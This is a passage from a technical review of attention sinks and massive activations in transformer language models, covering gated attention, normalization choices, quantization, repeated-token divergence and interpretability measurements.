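| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Sandwich normalization applies another RMSNorm to each block's output before it enters the residual stream. Without learned scales, no value in the normalized output could exceed $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for a vector with 4,096 dimensions. A single block therefore can't easily add a value in the thousands. The version with QK norm normalizes the queries and keys instead of the attention block's input. This nearly eliminates large activations, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that these activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

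DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, which acts on each value separately. A massive activation shrinks every other value in the vector under RMSNorm, but under DynamicTanh it only brings its own output closer to a fixed limit, so making it larger has little further effect. The model trained with DynamicTanh still had the highest sink rate in the table. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, although models with ordinary normalization use them to form sinks.

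Attention sinks and large activations also form without the squaring in SwiGLU feed-forward blocks. A model with the older GeLU block, which doesn't multiply two projections, had a largest activation of 3,369 and a sink rate of 69.3%. When every feed-forward block was replaced with another attention layer, the largest activation was only 637, but the sink rate rose to 73.9%. In that model, the large values built up over many layers.

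Qiu, Huang and colleagues got a much worse result with DynamicTanh. In their 2-billion-parameter models, it raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216, or about 29% higher perplexity. (They print the difference as 0.259, which matches a comparison with their gated model instead.) The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement with Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who used 0.0003 for both the standard and DynamicTanh models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model diverged at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005. DynamicTanh may therefore match RMSNorm at low learning rates but prevent a model from benefiting from higher ones.

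### Why small heads have fewer sinks

Reducing the head dimension from 128 to 8 almost eliminates sinks but raises perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from other keys, so it can't produce the gap between scores that a sink requires.

These models kept 32 heads, so their attention blocks also became smaller. Another set of runs held the total size constant. With 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink rate was 11.0% and perplexity was 10.7. With 16 heads of dimension 256, the sink rate was 52.1% and perplexity was 10.1. The head dimension therefore affects the sink rate even when the total size doesn't change.

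The explanation based on separate keys is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a smaller head also has shorter queries and values and writes to fewer directions in the residual stream. Its unwanted output may therefore interfere less, which would make a no-op less useful. Changing the key dimension while keeping the value dimension fixed would separate these explanations.

### Why a gate must depend on the current token

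A gate offers a more direct way to switch off a head. In gated attention, the model multiplies the output $o_i$ by a learned factor:

$$\hat o_i = o_i\odot\sigma(W_g h_i), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the normalized vector of the current token, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The factor can be a single number for the whole head or differ for each channel (each dimension of the head's output). If the factor is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

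A static gate replaces $\sigma(W_g h_i)$ with a learned vector $c$ that is the same for every token. This adds no new ability, because the matrix $W_O$ that follows could already include the same factor:

$$W_O(c\odot o_i)=\big(W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)o_i.$$

A static gate can weaken a head everywhere but can't make it dormant at one token and active at the next. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the sink rate was 42.2% with a static gate for each channel and 41.1% with a gate that depended only on position. It fell further, to 31.1%, with a gate that depended on the current word's starting vector. For some heads, the current word alone presumably determines whether the head should be active, as in the Bigram-Backcopy task, where certain characters are triggers. For an induction head, it also matters whether the word has occurred before.

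Different heads also need to switch off at different tokens. The sink rate was 31.2% when all heads shared a single gate, compared with 6.4% when each head had its own gate.

### Gated attention at scale

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares over 30 designs, mostly in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The table shows results after training on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over all layers.

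| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| For each channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| For each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Static | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

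The gate on the values depends on the token that supplies the value, not the token attending to it. It can make a sink's value small without a massive activation, but it can't turn a head off for only some attending tokens. With this gate, as expected, massive activations mostly disappear but much of the sink remains. The gate restricted to the range 0.5 to 1 can never turn a head off, and it leaves the sink almost unchanged.

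This restricted gate achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity with almost no change in attention to the first token, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise act as one linear map. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, without any gate, achieves about two thirds of the improvement. The researchers also attribute the static gate's improvement to nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear. A more likely reason is that the static gate changes how training proceeds.

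Gates may also reduce massive activations by weakening the gradients that reach the sink token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* derives this effect from the fact that a gate multiplies both the output and its gradient by the same factor. As a rough estimate, if the gate's value is unrelated to how much attention the sink receives, reducing the sink's attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and multiplying the gradient by 0.116 would make the gradient of the sink's value vector about 84 times smaller.

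Gated models also tolerate higher learning rates. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues doubled the peak learning rate of a 48-layer model to 0.008, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate and from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. In a longer run at the higher rate, only the ungated model diverged. Sandwich normalization also restored stability, with a perplexity of 7.41. Since models with this design still had sinks in the 7-billion-parameter experiments, the instability may come more from massive activations than from sinks.

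The largest difference appeared in long texts. The researchers trained models with and without gates to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE. RULER is a set of tests that require a model to find and combine information in long texts.

| Text length | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
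| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The two models perform almost equally before YaRN is applied, so attention to the sink does not seem to harm retrieval at lengths covered in training. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that changing RoPE disrupts the attention scores that the ungated model's sinks depend on. If so, sinks would be a weakness when a developer alters a trained model, though not necessarily in normal use.

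A model needs enough training to learn when to close its gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) trained models with about 1 million parameters for 1,500 steps, and the average gate value was still 0.686. Attention to the first token was 26.1% with a gate and 31.6% without, but this difference is inconclusive because three ungated runs with different random seeds ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

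Adding a gate to a trained model may not work well. Shi and colleagues added gates to two Qwen3 models during fine-tuning and got worse results than with WeMask, their own method of masking part of the first token's vector. They suggest that adding a gate this late disrupts what the model has already learned.

### Released models with gates or learned sink scores

Several developers have adopted one of these designs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes adding $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, where $b$ is a number learned for each head. Miller's formula adds 1 instead. According to the model card, the purpose is to let a head pay no attention to any token. A key bias with a zero value vector differs from this design only in that its score depends on the current query.

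Xiaomi uses the same design in a model that combines full attention with attention limited to a short window of recent tokens. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the learned score substantially improves models with such windows. This makes sense because the learned score is always available, even after the first token falls outside the window and can no longer serve as a sink.

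Other developers use gates. Raschka's *Gated attention* describes how three model families place them, and Rizwan and colleagues describe Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The remaining layers in the Qwen and Kimi models use forms of linear attention, which replace softmax with a running summary of the text.

| Model | Layers with gated softmax attention | Total layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12 | 48 |
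| Qwen3.5 397B | 15 | 60 |
| Trinity Large | 60 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 93 |

Alibaba Cloud says the gate in Qwen3-Next helps eliminate sinks and massive activations and keeps the model numerically stable. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next than in other models and a largest activation of only 38.5. But one dimension was still larger than the others at nearly all tokens, which makes it an outlier feature rather than a massive activation, so a gate on attention doesn't remove every kind of unusually large value.

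According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot AI reports Kimi K3's benchmark scores on texts of up to 1 million tokens but no measurements of attention sinks. Good scores on long texts can't show whether the model's gates removed the sinks.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares the two main remedies. In a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, a gate for each head gave an average benchmark score of 64.4, compared with 62.5 for sink tokens, and the developers chose the gate. The advantage may again come partly from the gate's nonlinearity, so the result doesn't show that a gate is a better no-op.

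Researchers disagree about whether GPT-OSS has attention sinks and massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that its real tokens have neither. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found sinks that appear and disappear from layer to layer in the 20-billion-parameter version, and suggest that the model still relies on massive activations at the BOS token. They argue that it does so because the learned score has no value vector and therefore can't add a constant to the output. But massive activations disappeared when Gu and colleagues used key biases, which also have no value vector, so the missing value vector is not a sufficient explanation. The weights are public, so measuring both sizes of the model on the same texts, with and without a BOS token, could settle the disagreement.

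### Effects on quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, and large activations make it harder. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 values. If these were evenly spaced between −2,622 and 2,622, they would be about 350 apart, and activations of ordinary size would become indistinguishable. Practical methods use separate scales for different groups of numbers, but a large value still reduces the precision of the others in its group.

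Qiu, Huang and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of a 24-billion-parameter model with gated attention to 4 bits, using a standard method for smoothing out large values. Quantization lowered the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 51.2. They also trained a version with GatedNorm, which adds a gate after each RMSNorm to reduce outlier features, and its score fell from 54.8 to 53.6. GatedNorm raised the score before quantization by 2.1 points, but reduced the loss from quantization by only 0.3 points, from 1.5 to 1.2. Both versions have gated attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing sinks helps.

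### Whether models can do without them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that designers can suppress either phenomenon without making a model worse at predicting text. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head should act only at a trigger, because the theorem concerns attention without gates. A gate makes the same task easy without a sink. At the trigger, the gate is nearly 1, and the head can give BOS a very low score and all other tokens equal scores, so it outputs the average of those other tokens. Everywhere else the gate is nearly 0, which suppresses the output wherever the attention goes.

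The successful designs therefore give heads another way to perform a no-op. Gates suppress a head's output, sigmoid attention lets all attention weights be small, and a key bias moves the sink from a token into the model's parameters. When Gu and colleagues removed the learned biases from trained models, performance dropped considerably. None of these experiments shows that models can work without no-ops.

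A gate isn't an exact substitute for a sink, however, because it is computed from information available before the head attends to other tokens. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, where the current token's vector contains nothing about the previous token, so a gate there couldn't depend on whether that token was an apostrophe. A sink head's attention can, because its query is compared with the apostrophe's key. A gated model might move this function to a later layer or keep a sink in a few heads.

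Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that large values serve a necessary purpose, because RMSNorm lets a model use them to adjust the size of the other values in a vector. In one of their models, the learned scale for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, which nearly eliminated the large value after it reduced the others.

One experiment limited activations to a maximum size during training to test whether models need massive activations. Training diverged with a limit of 100, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, the model trained successfully even with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. These results are compatible with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Limiting activations damages a model that relies on large values, but a model hardly needs those values if it has another way to control its outputs.

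The evidence that this substitution does no harm is weaker, because the 7-billion-parameter comparison relies on perplexity. Suppose a design harms a skill that matters at one token in 1,000 and raises the loss there by 3. The average loss would rise by only 0.003 and perplexity from 10.00 to 10.03, a change that rounding would hide. Gated attention is a real example of a small change in perplexity accompanying a large change in ability, though in this case the ability improved. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate improved perplexity by less than 1%, from 6.18 to 6.13. After they extended the context of models trained on that much text to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 27 points higher on RULER.

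## Studies that use sinks to explain model behaviour

Dropping the first tokens from the cache ruins a model's output, which shows that the model depends on them but explains little about what it does in normal use. An explanation of a behaviour should predict when the behaviour occurs, preferably in cases that weren't used to develop the explanation. Changing the proposed mechanism should also change the behaviour without damaging the model in general.

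Each part helps avoid a different mistake. A measure of sinks might predict errors only because both depend on something else, such as question difficulty. If errors appear after an intervention, the cause might just be that the intervention produces an internal vector unlike any that occurred in training, as zero ablation probably does.

### Repeated words

A language model asked to repeat a word many times often does so for a while and then switches to unrelated text. In one example, the original Llama 7B repeated "poem" and then wrote paragraphs about the Industrial Revolution in the United States. Nasr and colleagues first described this failure in 2023, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the mechanism that creates the attention sink.

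In Llama 2 7B, this mechanism has two stages. In the first layer, a token's query and key are almost perpendicular, so heads attend more to other tokens than to the token itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value. This difference is clear enough for a single neuron in the first feed-forward block to separate first tokens from all others. In layer 2, neuron 7890 then adds the massive activation. Yu and colleagues had found the same neuron while searching for super weights.

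The first layer therefore doesn't detect the start of a text as such. It detects an attention output that consists of a single token's value, and a repeated word can produce the same output. Gu and colleagues proved this for texts in which one token repeats from the start. Their proof covers models without positional encoding and models in which positions affect only the attention scores, as in RoPE, ALiBi and relative encodings. In these models every copy starts with the same vector, so every copy also has the same value $v$ in a given head. The head's output for copy $t$ is

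$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}\,v=v\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}=v.$$

Positions can change the individual attention weights, but the weights add up to one, so the weighted average of identical values is always $v$. The feed-forward block then receives the same input for every copy and produces the same output, so all copies leave the first layer with identical vectors. The same argument applies to each later layer, so if the first copy gets a massive activation, all the others do too.

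The first token then has to share its attention with the copies. Without positional encoding, token $t$ gives each of the $t$ copies exactly $1/t$ of its attention. For RoPE, Gu and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the share of any one copy,

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest magnitude a score can have. With $\xi=3$, the limit is 86% at 64 tokens and 29% at 1,000. The proof therefore can't account for the sink rate of zero that they measured in Llama and Mistral on repeated tokens. Real heads apparently spread their attention far more evenly than the limit requires.

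Yona and colleagues extend the argument to real prompts, which usually begin with a BOS token and an instruction rather than the repeated word. As the number of copies grows, the tokens before them get a shrinking share of the attention. For example, if ten tokens precede the repeated word and each has an attention score 2 higher than a copy's, then together the ten tokens get $10e^2/(10e^2+n)$ of the attention after $n$ copies. This is 42% after 100 copies, 7% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. In the limit, the last copy has the same final vector it would have if the word were the entire text. The model then predicts what it would predict after the single word "poem", which almost anything can follow.

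This theorem would also hold for a model without sinks, so evidence that sinks are involved must come from interventions. When Yona and colleagues zeroed the neurons that produce the massive activation, the vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens became much shorter. They then tried a narrower fix in Llama 2 7B, recording the value of neuron 7890 at the prompt's second token, which is normally not a sink, and imposing that value at every later position. The first token keeps its massive activation, but no other token can acquire one through this neuron. In examples from the original Llama 7B, the model kept repeating the word when this kind of fix was applied.

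The table shows how many repetitions it took to create sinks in four models, and by how many percentage points the fix changed their scores on five standard tests.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Neurons involved | Average change | Largest drop on one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 450 | 7003 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 7890, 10411 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 7310, 8572 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
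| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 198, 2427 | – | – |

The fix has small side effects, although Mistral's score fell on all five tests. In Llama 2 7B, the fix should also suppress the massive activation at the first full stop, which probably comes from the same neuron. If it does, losing that activation hardly affects the model's scores on these tests as long as the first token keeps its own massive activation.

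If this account is right, other sequences could have the same effect on the first layer without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found such sequences, and their tokens had vectors about as long as those of real sinks, so a filter that only looks for repeated words wouldn't remove the cause. This matters for security because models that diverge in this way have sometimes reproduced parts of their training data. It is still unclear how a sink would lead to that.

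So the account meets both parts of the standard, but with gaps. The evidence that the fix changes the output is a set of examples, with no failure rates from before and after the fix. Some words, including "dust", don't create sinks in Llama 2 7B however often they repeat, and the account doesn't predict which words these are. The way the first layer marks the first token also appears to be specific to Llama 2. In Pythia 12B, 50 repetitions were enough to disrupt the output, far fewer than in the table, and Yona and colleagues list no sink neurons for that model.

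### The apostrophe head

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a much smaller case. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. To see what the sink contributes, suppose that only these two tokens have scores high enough to matter. The weight on the previous token is then

$$A_{\text{prev}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_{\text{BOS}}-s_{\text{prev}}}}.$$

The BOS token's score acts as a threshold for switching the head on or off. The previous token gets 98% of the head's attention if it scores 4 above BOS, and 2% if it scores 4 below. With value vectors of length 1 for the previous token and 0.01 for BOS, the head's output has a length of about 0.98 in the first case and at most 0.03 in the second.

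The sink therefore explains why the head stays inactive after most tokens, but not why an apostrophe scores above the threshold or why it has to be the previous token. Those depend on the head's queries and keys. The sink also doesn't determine what the head does when it is active, which depends on the apostrophe's value vector and on how later layers use it.

Barbero and colleagues plotted this head's attention and the lengths of its value vectors, which is enough to predict when the head is active. They did not link the head to any particular prediction, such as the letters that follow an apostrophe. In another experiment they removed the BOS token from the whole prompt, but this affects too many heads to show what this one does. A better test would block attention to BOS in this head alone. If the account is right, the head would then write ordinary words' values into the residual stream,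 so predictions should get worse mainly where there is no apostrophe. Zeroing the head's output should instead harm predictions after an apostrophe.

The threshold also depends on text length. Barbero and colleagues note that the two modes are distinct only for texts like those in training, because attention eventually disperses as a text gets longer. In a very long text, the head should therefore have more effect when dormant and less when active.

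### Compression in the middle layers

A third line of research uses massive activations to explain why the middle layers of a model differ from the early and late ones. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of a text's tokens after some layer, and let $\sigma_j$ be its singular values. The share of the matrix's squared size that lies along direction $j$ is $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$, and the entropy of these shares is

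$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j .$$

Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. In many models, entropy falls sharply after the early layers and recovers near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* derives the valley from the length of the first token's vector. Let $M$ be the squared length of that vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xu\rVert^2$ over all vectors $u$ of length 1. Choosing $u$ in the direction of the first token's vector already gives at least $M$, so

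$$p_1\ge p=\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

The entropy is highest if the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions. When $p$ is close to 1, this gives

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{r-1}.$$

In the earlier example from Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector accounted for about 98% of the total squared size of the token vectors in a 1,000-token text. This limits the entropy to at most 0.24, using natural logarithms, compared with 6.9 for 1,000 equally strong directions.

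To test whether massive activations cause the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward block in the first layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the BOS token. The BOS vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate in the middle layers dropped from at least 85% to zero. The change in entropy doesn't follow from the theorem, because the other tokens' vectors could have been compressed too. The result suggests that most of the measured compression comes from a single token.

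Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but correlated more weakly, at 0.58, with changes in the sink rate. In some models the sinks remained after the compression had disappeared. In Gemma 7B, the BOS vector is long from the beginning, and the model reaches the compressed state by shortening the other tokens' vectors.

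Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to propose that models process text in three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens. Massive activations then appear, and the middle layers, from about 20% to 85% of the model's depth, mix little information and hold compressed representations. In the last layers, the vectors return to similar lengths and many heads attend to nearby tokens, which helps the model predict a specific next word.

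The theory predicts that the best layer to read from depends on the task. For embedding tasks, which represent a text as a vector for purposes such as search or classification, the compressed middle layers should work best. Across 32 such tasks, performance peaked at 25–75% of the model's depth, where it was 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers. Predicting the next word should require the full depth. To test this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the model's final output matrix to earlier layers. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed until about halfway through the model and then rose.

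These patterns fit the theory but are weak evidence that massive activations cause them. Earlier research had found that middle layers do well on embedding tasks, so the theory explains a known result. The output matrix is trained only on the last layer's output, so late layers would have an advantage in the next-word test with or without compression.

The depths also don't match well. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32, so the compressed phase should cover nearly the whole model. That doesn't explain why performance would peak between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers.

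The proposed mechanism also has a problem. The entropy measures how much tokens differ within one text, but a classifier has to tell different texts apart. The first token's vector is almost the same in every text, so it can't help with that. If a classifier uses only the last token, the massive activation isn't in its input. If it uses an average over all tokens, the massive activation shifts the average by nearly the same amount for all texts of equal length.

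Meeting the second part of the standard would require repeating the task measurements after the ablation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, sinks and vector lengths in the altered model, but not its performance on either kind of task. Another test would use models without massive activations, such as OLMo 2 7B or a model with gated attention. If embedding performance peaks in the middle layers of these models too, the peak there must have a different cause.

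### Whether sinks tag parts of a text

In the studies above, sinks serve as thresholds or constants. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that some sinks also help a model divide a text into parts, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink in the middle of a text catches the attention of the tokens after it. Attention then copies the sink's value vector into those tokens' residual streams, which tags them as a group, and later layers can use the tag to find them.

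A small example from their theory shows how this could work. The task is to average the numbers after a separator, wherever the separator is. Each number $x$ has the vector $(x,-1)$, and the separator has $(0,-s)$. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For a number $x_i$ after the separator, the score is $s$ with the separator and $x_ix_k+1$ with a number $x_k$. If $s$ is large enough, the separator gets nearly all the attention.

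In the sequence 1, 3, separator, 2, 4 with $s=100$, the separator's value is $(0,100)$, so the numbers after it become about $(2,99)$ and $(4,99)$. The causal mask prevents the numbers before it from attending to it, so they end up with 0 in the second coordinate. The separator also ends up with 0 there, because it adds 100 to its own −100. The second layer then scores tokens by their second coordinate, so the last token divides its attention equally between 2 and 4 and outputs their average, 3.

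Zhang and colleagues prove that these particular weights solve the averaging task. They describe the mechanism as necessary, but their theorem doesn't rule out a solution without a sink. Ran-Milo's theorem does rule out such a solution for the trigger task.

Zhang and colleagues accept the earlier accounts of the first-token sink and claim tags only for sinks that appear later, so for the first token their mechanism does not conflict with the evidence that sink values are constant. A constant value can also carry information, because some tokens receive it and others do not. In the example, the tag is always $(0,100)$, and it shows only that a token comes after the separator.

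However, constant values are a problem if several sinks are supposed to mark different parts of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the nearly constant vectors of tokens with massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. All such tokens in a text have nearly the same normalized vector, so they have nearly the same value and would apply the same tag. In Llama 2 7B, the combined contribution of the first word and the first full stop is about the same at every position, so these sinks don't distinguish tokens before the full stop from tokens after it.

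Tags would have to come from sinks with different vectors. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes some candidates, which emerge in the middle layers as the main sink weakens. These sinks differ in strength, and the paper groups them by where they arise and how many layers they last. It finds three groups in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B.

Zhang and colleagues' own evidence comes mainly from Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed two groups depending on which sink each token attended to, so the two sinks must have had different values, unlike those in Llama 2 7B. The same groups were visible in the residual stream at layer 17, but the stream would preserve a tag up to that layer even if nothing used it. Tokens in the same part of a text may also resemble one another for other reasons, such as a shared topic.

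To find out whether the model uses the tags, Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with three methods. One of them, OATS, preserves low-rank structure in the weight matrices. Removing the low-rank part from one layer's attention weights eliminated the sinks in the head they examined. In another head, a sink survived compression with OATS but not with the other two methods. They tested the compressed models on MMLU with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. All three performed similarly without examples, but adding examples gave the OATS model a growing lead. Examples didn't help the model compressed with SparseGPT, one of the other methods.

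We would expect this if tags help a model keep examples apart. But the three methods change weights throughout the model, and learning from examples could depend on many of the things OATS preserves. A more specific test would give one token the tag of a neighboring example and check whether the model treats the token as part of that example.

A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds experiments with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes could extract information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. In reasoning models, the mechanism involved more heads and accounted for more of the variation between token vectors.

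### Hallucination, long texts and reasoning

Several studies from 2026 link sinks to hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from scores that measure how much attention tokens attract. It achieved state-of-the-art results on popular datasets. They also showed mathematically that earlier detectors based on attention maps implicitly depend on the same scores.

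The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, although its only input was attention weights. This doesn't fit an explanation based on dormant heads, whose sinks have short value vectors. The tokens it relied on could be broadcasting sinks like those in DINOv2, or informative tokens that receive a lot of attention, which Su and colleagues would not count as sinks. The classifier meets the first part of the standard, but predicting hallucinations doesn't show that sinks cause them.

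The evidence from models that process both images and text has a similar weakness. *SAGE* (2026) reports that these models often hallucinate within five tokens of generating a sink token, typically a punctuation mark. But punctuation is so common that many errors would follow it by chance. If a comma or full stop appears every ten tokens, half of all randomly placed errors would fall within the five tokens after one. The share of hallucinations that follow a sink token is therefore informative only when compared with this base rate.

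*SAGE* proposes that sinks take attention away from the image, so the model relies too much on the text it has already written. Some methods for reducing hallucination therefore move attention from sinks to the image. If such a method works, the benefit may come from the extra attention to the image rather than from weakening the sinks. Moving the same amount of attention from ordinary words to the image would be a useful control. *KVSmooth* (2026) also points out that existing methods weaken sinks without an explanation of why sinks would trigger hallucinations.

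*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* tested whether the tokens that receive the most attention are especially important in models that generate images from text. At each step of generation, the researchers suppressed the tokens that received unusually high attention, and this did not cause the harm they had expected. The finding may not apply to language models, which depend heavily on their first token.

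Sinks may also contribute to failures on long texts. The gated model kept more of its accuracy after its context was extended with YaRN, which is consistent with this idea, but training with a gate changes much else besides the sinks.

Shi and colleagues found a very small effect on reasoning. When they masked 10% of the dimensions of the first token's vector in Qwen3 4B, accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, rose from 37.25% to 37.76%, or about 15 more correct answers out of about 3,000. They attribute such gains to attention that adapts better to each input. If they are right, the newly correct answers should mostly be on questions where masking changed the model's attention the most.

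## How sinks distort interpretability measurements

A circuit analysis identifies the attention heads and other parts of a model that together produce one behavior, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text. Researchers write prompts that call for the behavior, look at where heads attend, compare internal vectors, and remove or swap parts to see which matter. Sinks and massive activations can distort all these measurements. Most remedies are simple, but a remedy that works in one model can fail in another.

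### Attention maps

An attention map makes a sink look important even if its value vector is tiny, which is why Elhage and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already proposed a similar correction, which shows the length of each token's contribution to the head's output:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

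Here $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$, written as a row, and $b_V$ is a bias that some models add. The formula includes the output matrix $W_O$ because that matrix can also lengthen or shorten a value before it reaches the residual stream.

Suppose a head gives a separator 80% of its attention, a verb 15% and another word 5%, and the vectors $f(x)$ of these tokens have lengths 0.05, 1 and 0.8. Their contributions have lengths 0.04, 0.15 and 0.04. The verb contributes almost four times as much as the separator, although it gets less than a fifth as much attention.

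Kobayashi and colleagues applied the correction to BERT, using the same Wikipedia texts as Clark and colleagues. Separators and punctuation still had high attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Clark and colleagues had inferred from small gradients that attention to separators is a no-op, and these direct measurements of what the head collects support that inference. The correction also matters for ordinary words, because BERT gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but its attention weights hardly depend on how common a word is.

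Kobayashi and colleagues compared the corrected maps from a German-to-English translation model with human judgments of which German word corresponds to which English one. The maps matched those judgments better than the raw weights did.

Length still doesn't measure direction, so two long contributions can both look important even when they cancel each other. A sink that adds the same sizable vector at every position, as some do in Llama 2 7B, also still looks important after the correction. Subtracting each head's average output first would remove that constant vector.

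Another common fix is to delete the sink's column from the attention map, which is safe only if the other weights keep their original values. If a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink, rescaling the remaining 1% to add up to 100% makes that dormant head look fully active.

HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads that Anthropic released in May 2026, excludes the first position and does not rescale the remaining weights. It colors each token by its highest attention weight and groups texts by how strongly the head responds to them. According to the *headvis* documentation, these maximums exclude both the row and the column of the first position. The column contains other tokens' attention to the first one. The row contains only the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, so including it would give every text the highest possible score. Sinks at later full stops or line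 breaks would still count. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models by June 2026. Its treatment of sinks therefore affects many researchers' first view of a head.

### Similarity measures

Researchers often use cosine similarity to test whether a model represents two words or texts in a similar way. It is a sum with one term for each dimension:

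$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

One large dimension can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose two 768-dimensional vectors both have a value of 100 in the last dimension, and their other values are 1 or −1 at random. Their cosine similarity is about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, although they are unrelated in the other 767 dimensions.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this effect in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and one other transformer. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random words. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one dimension changed the ranking of word pairs by similarity so much that the new scores explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

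These large dimensions often respond to the first position or to full stops, where sinks also occur. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. The average for tokens in other positions was 0.62.

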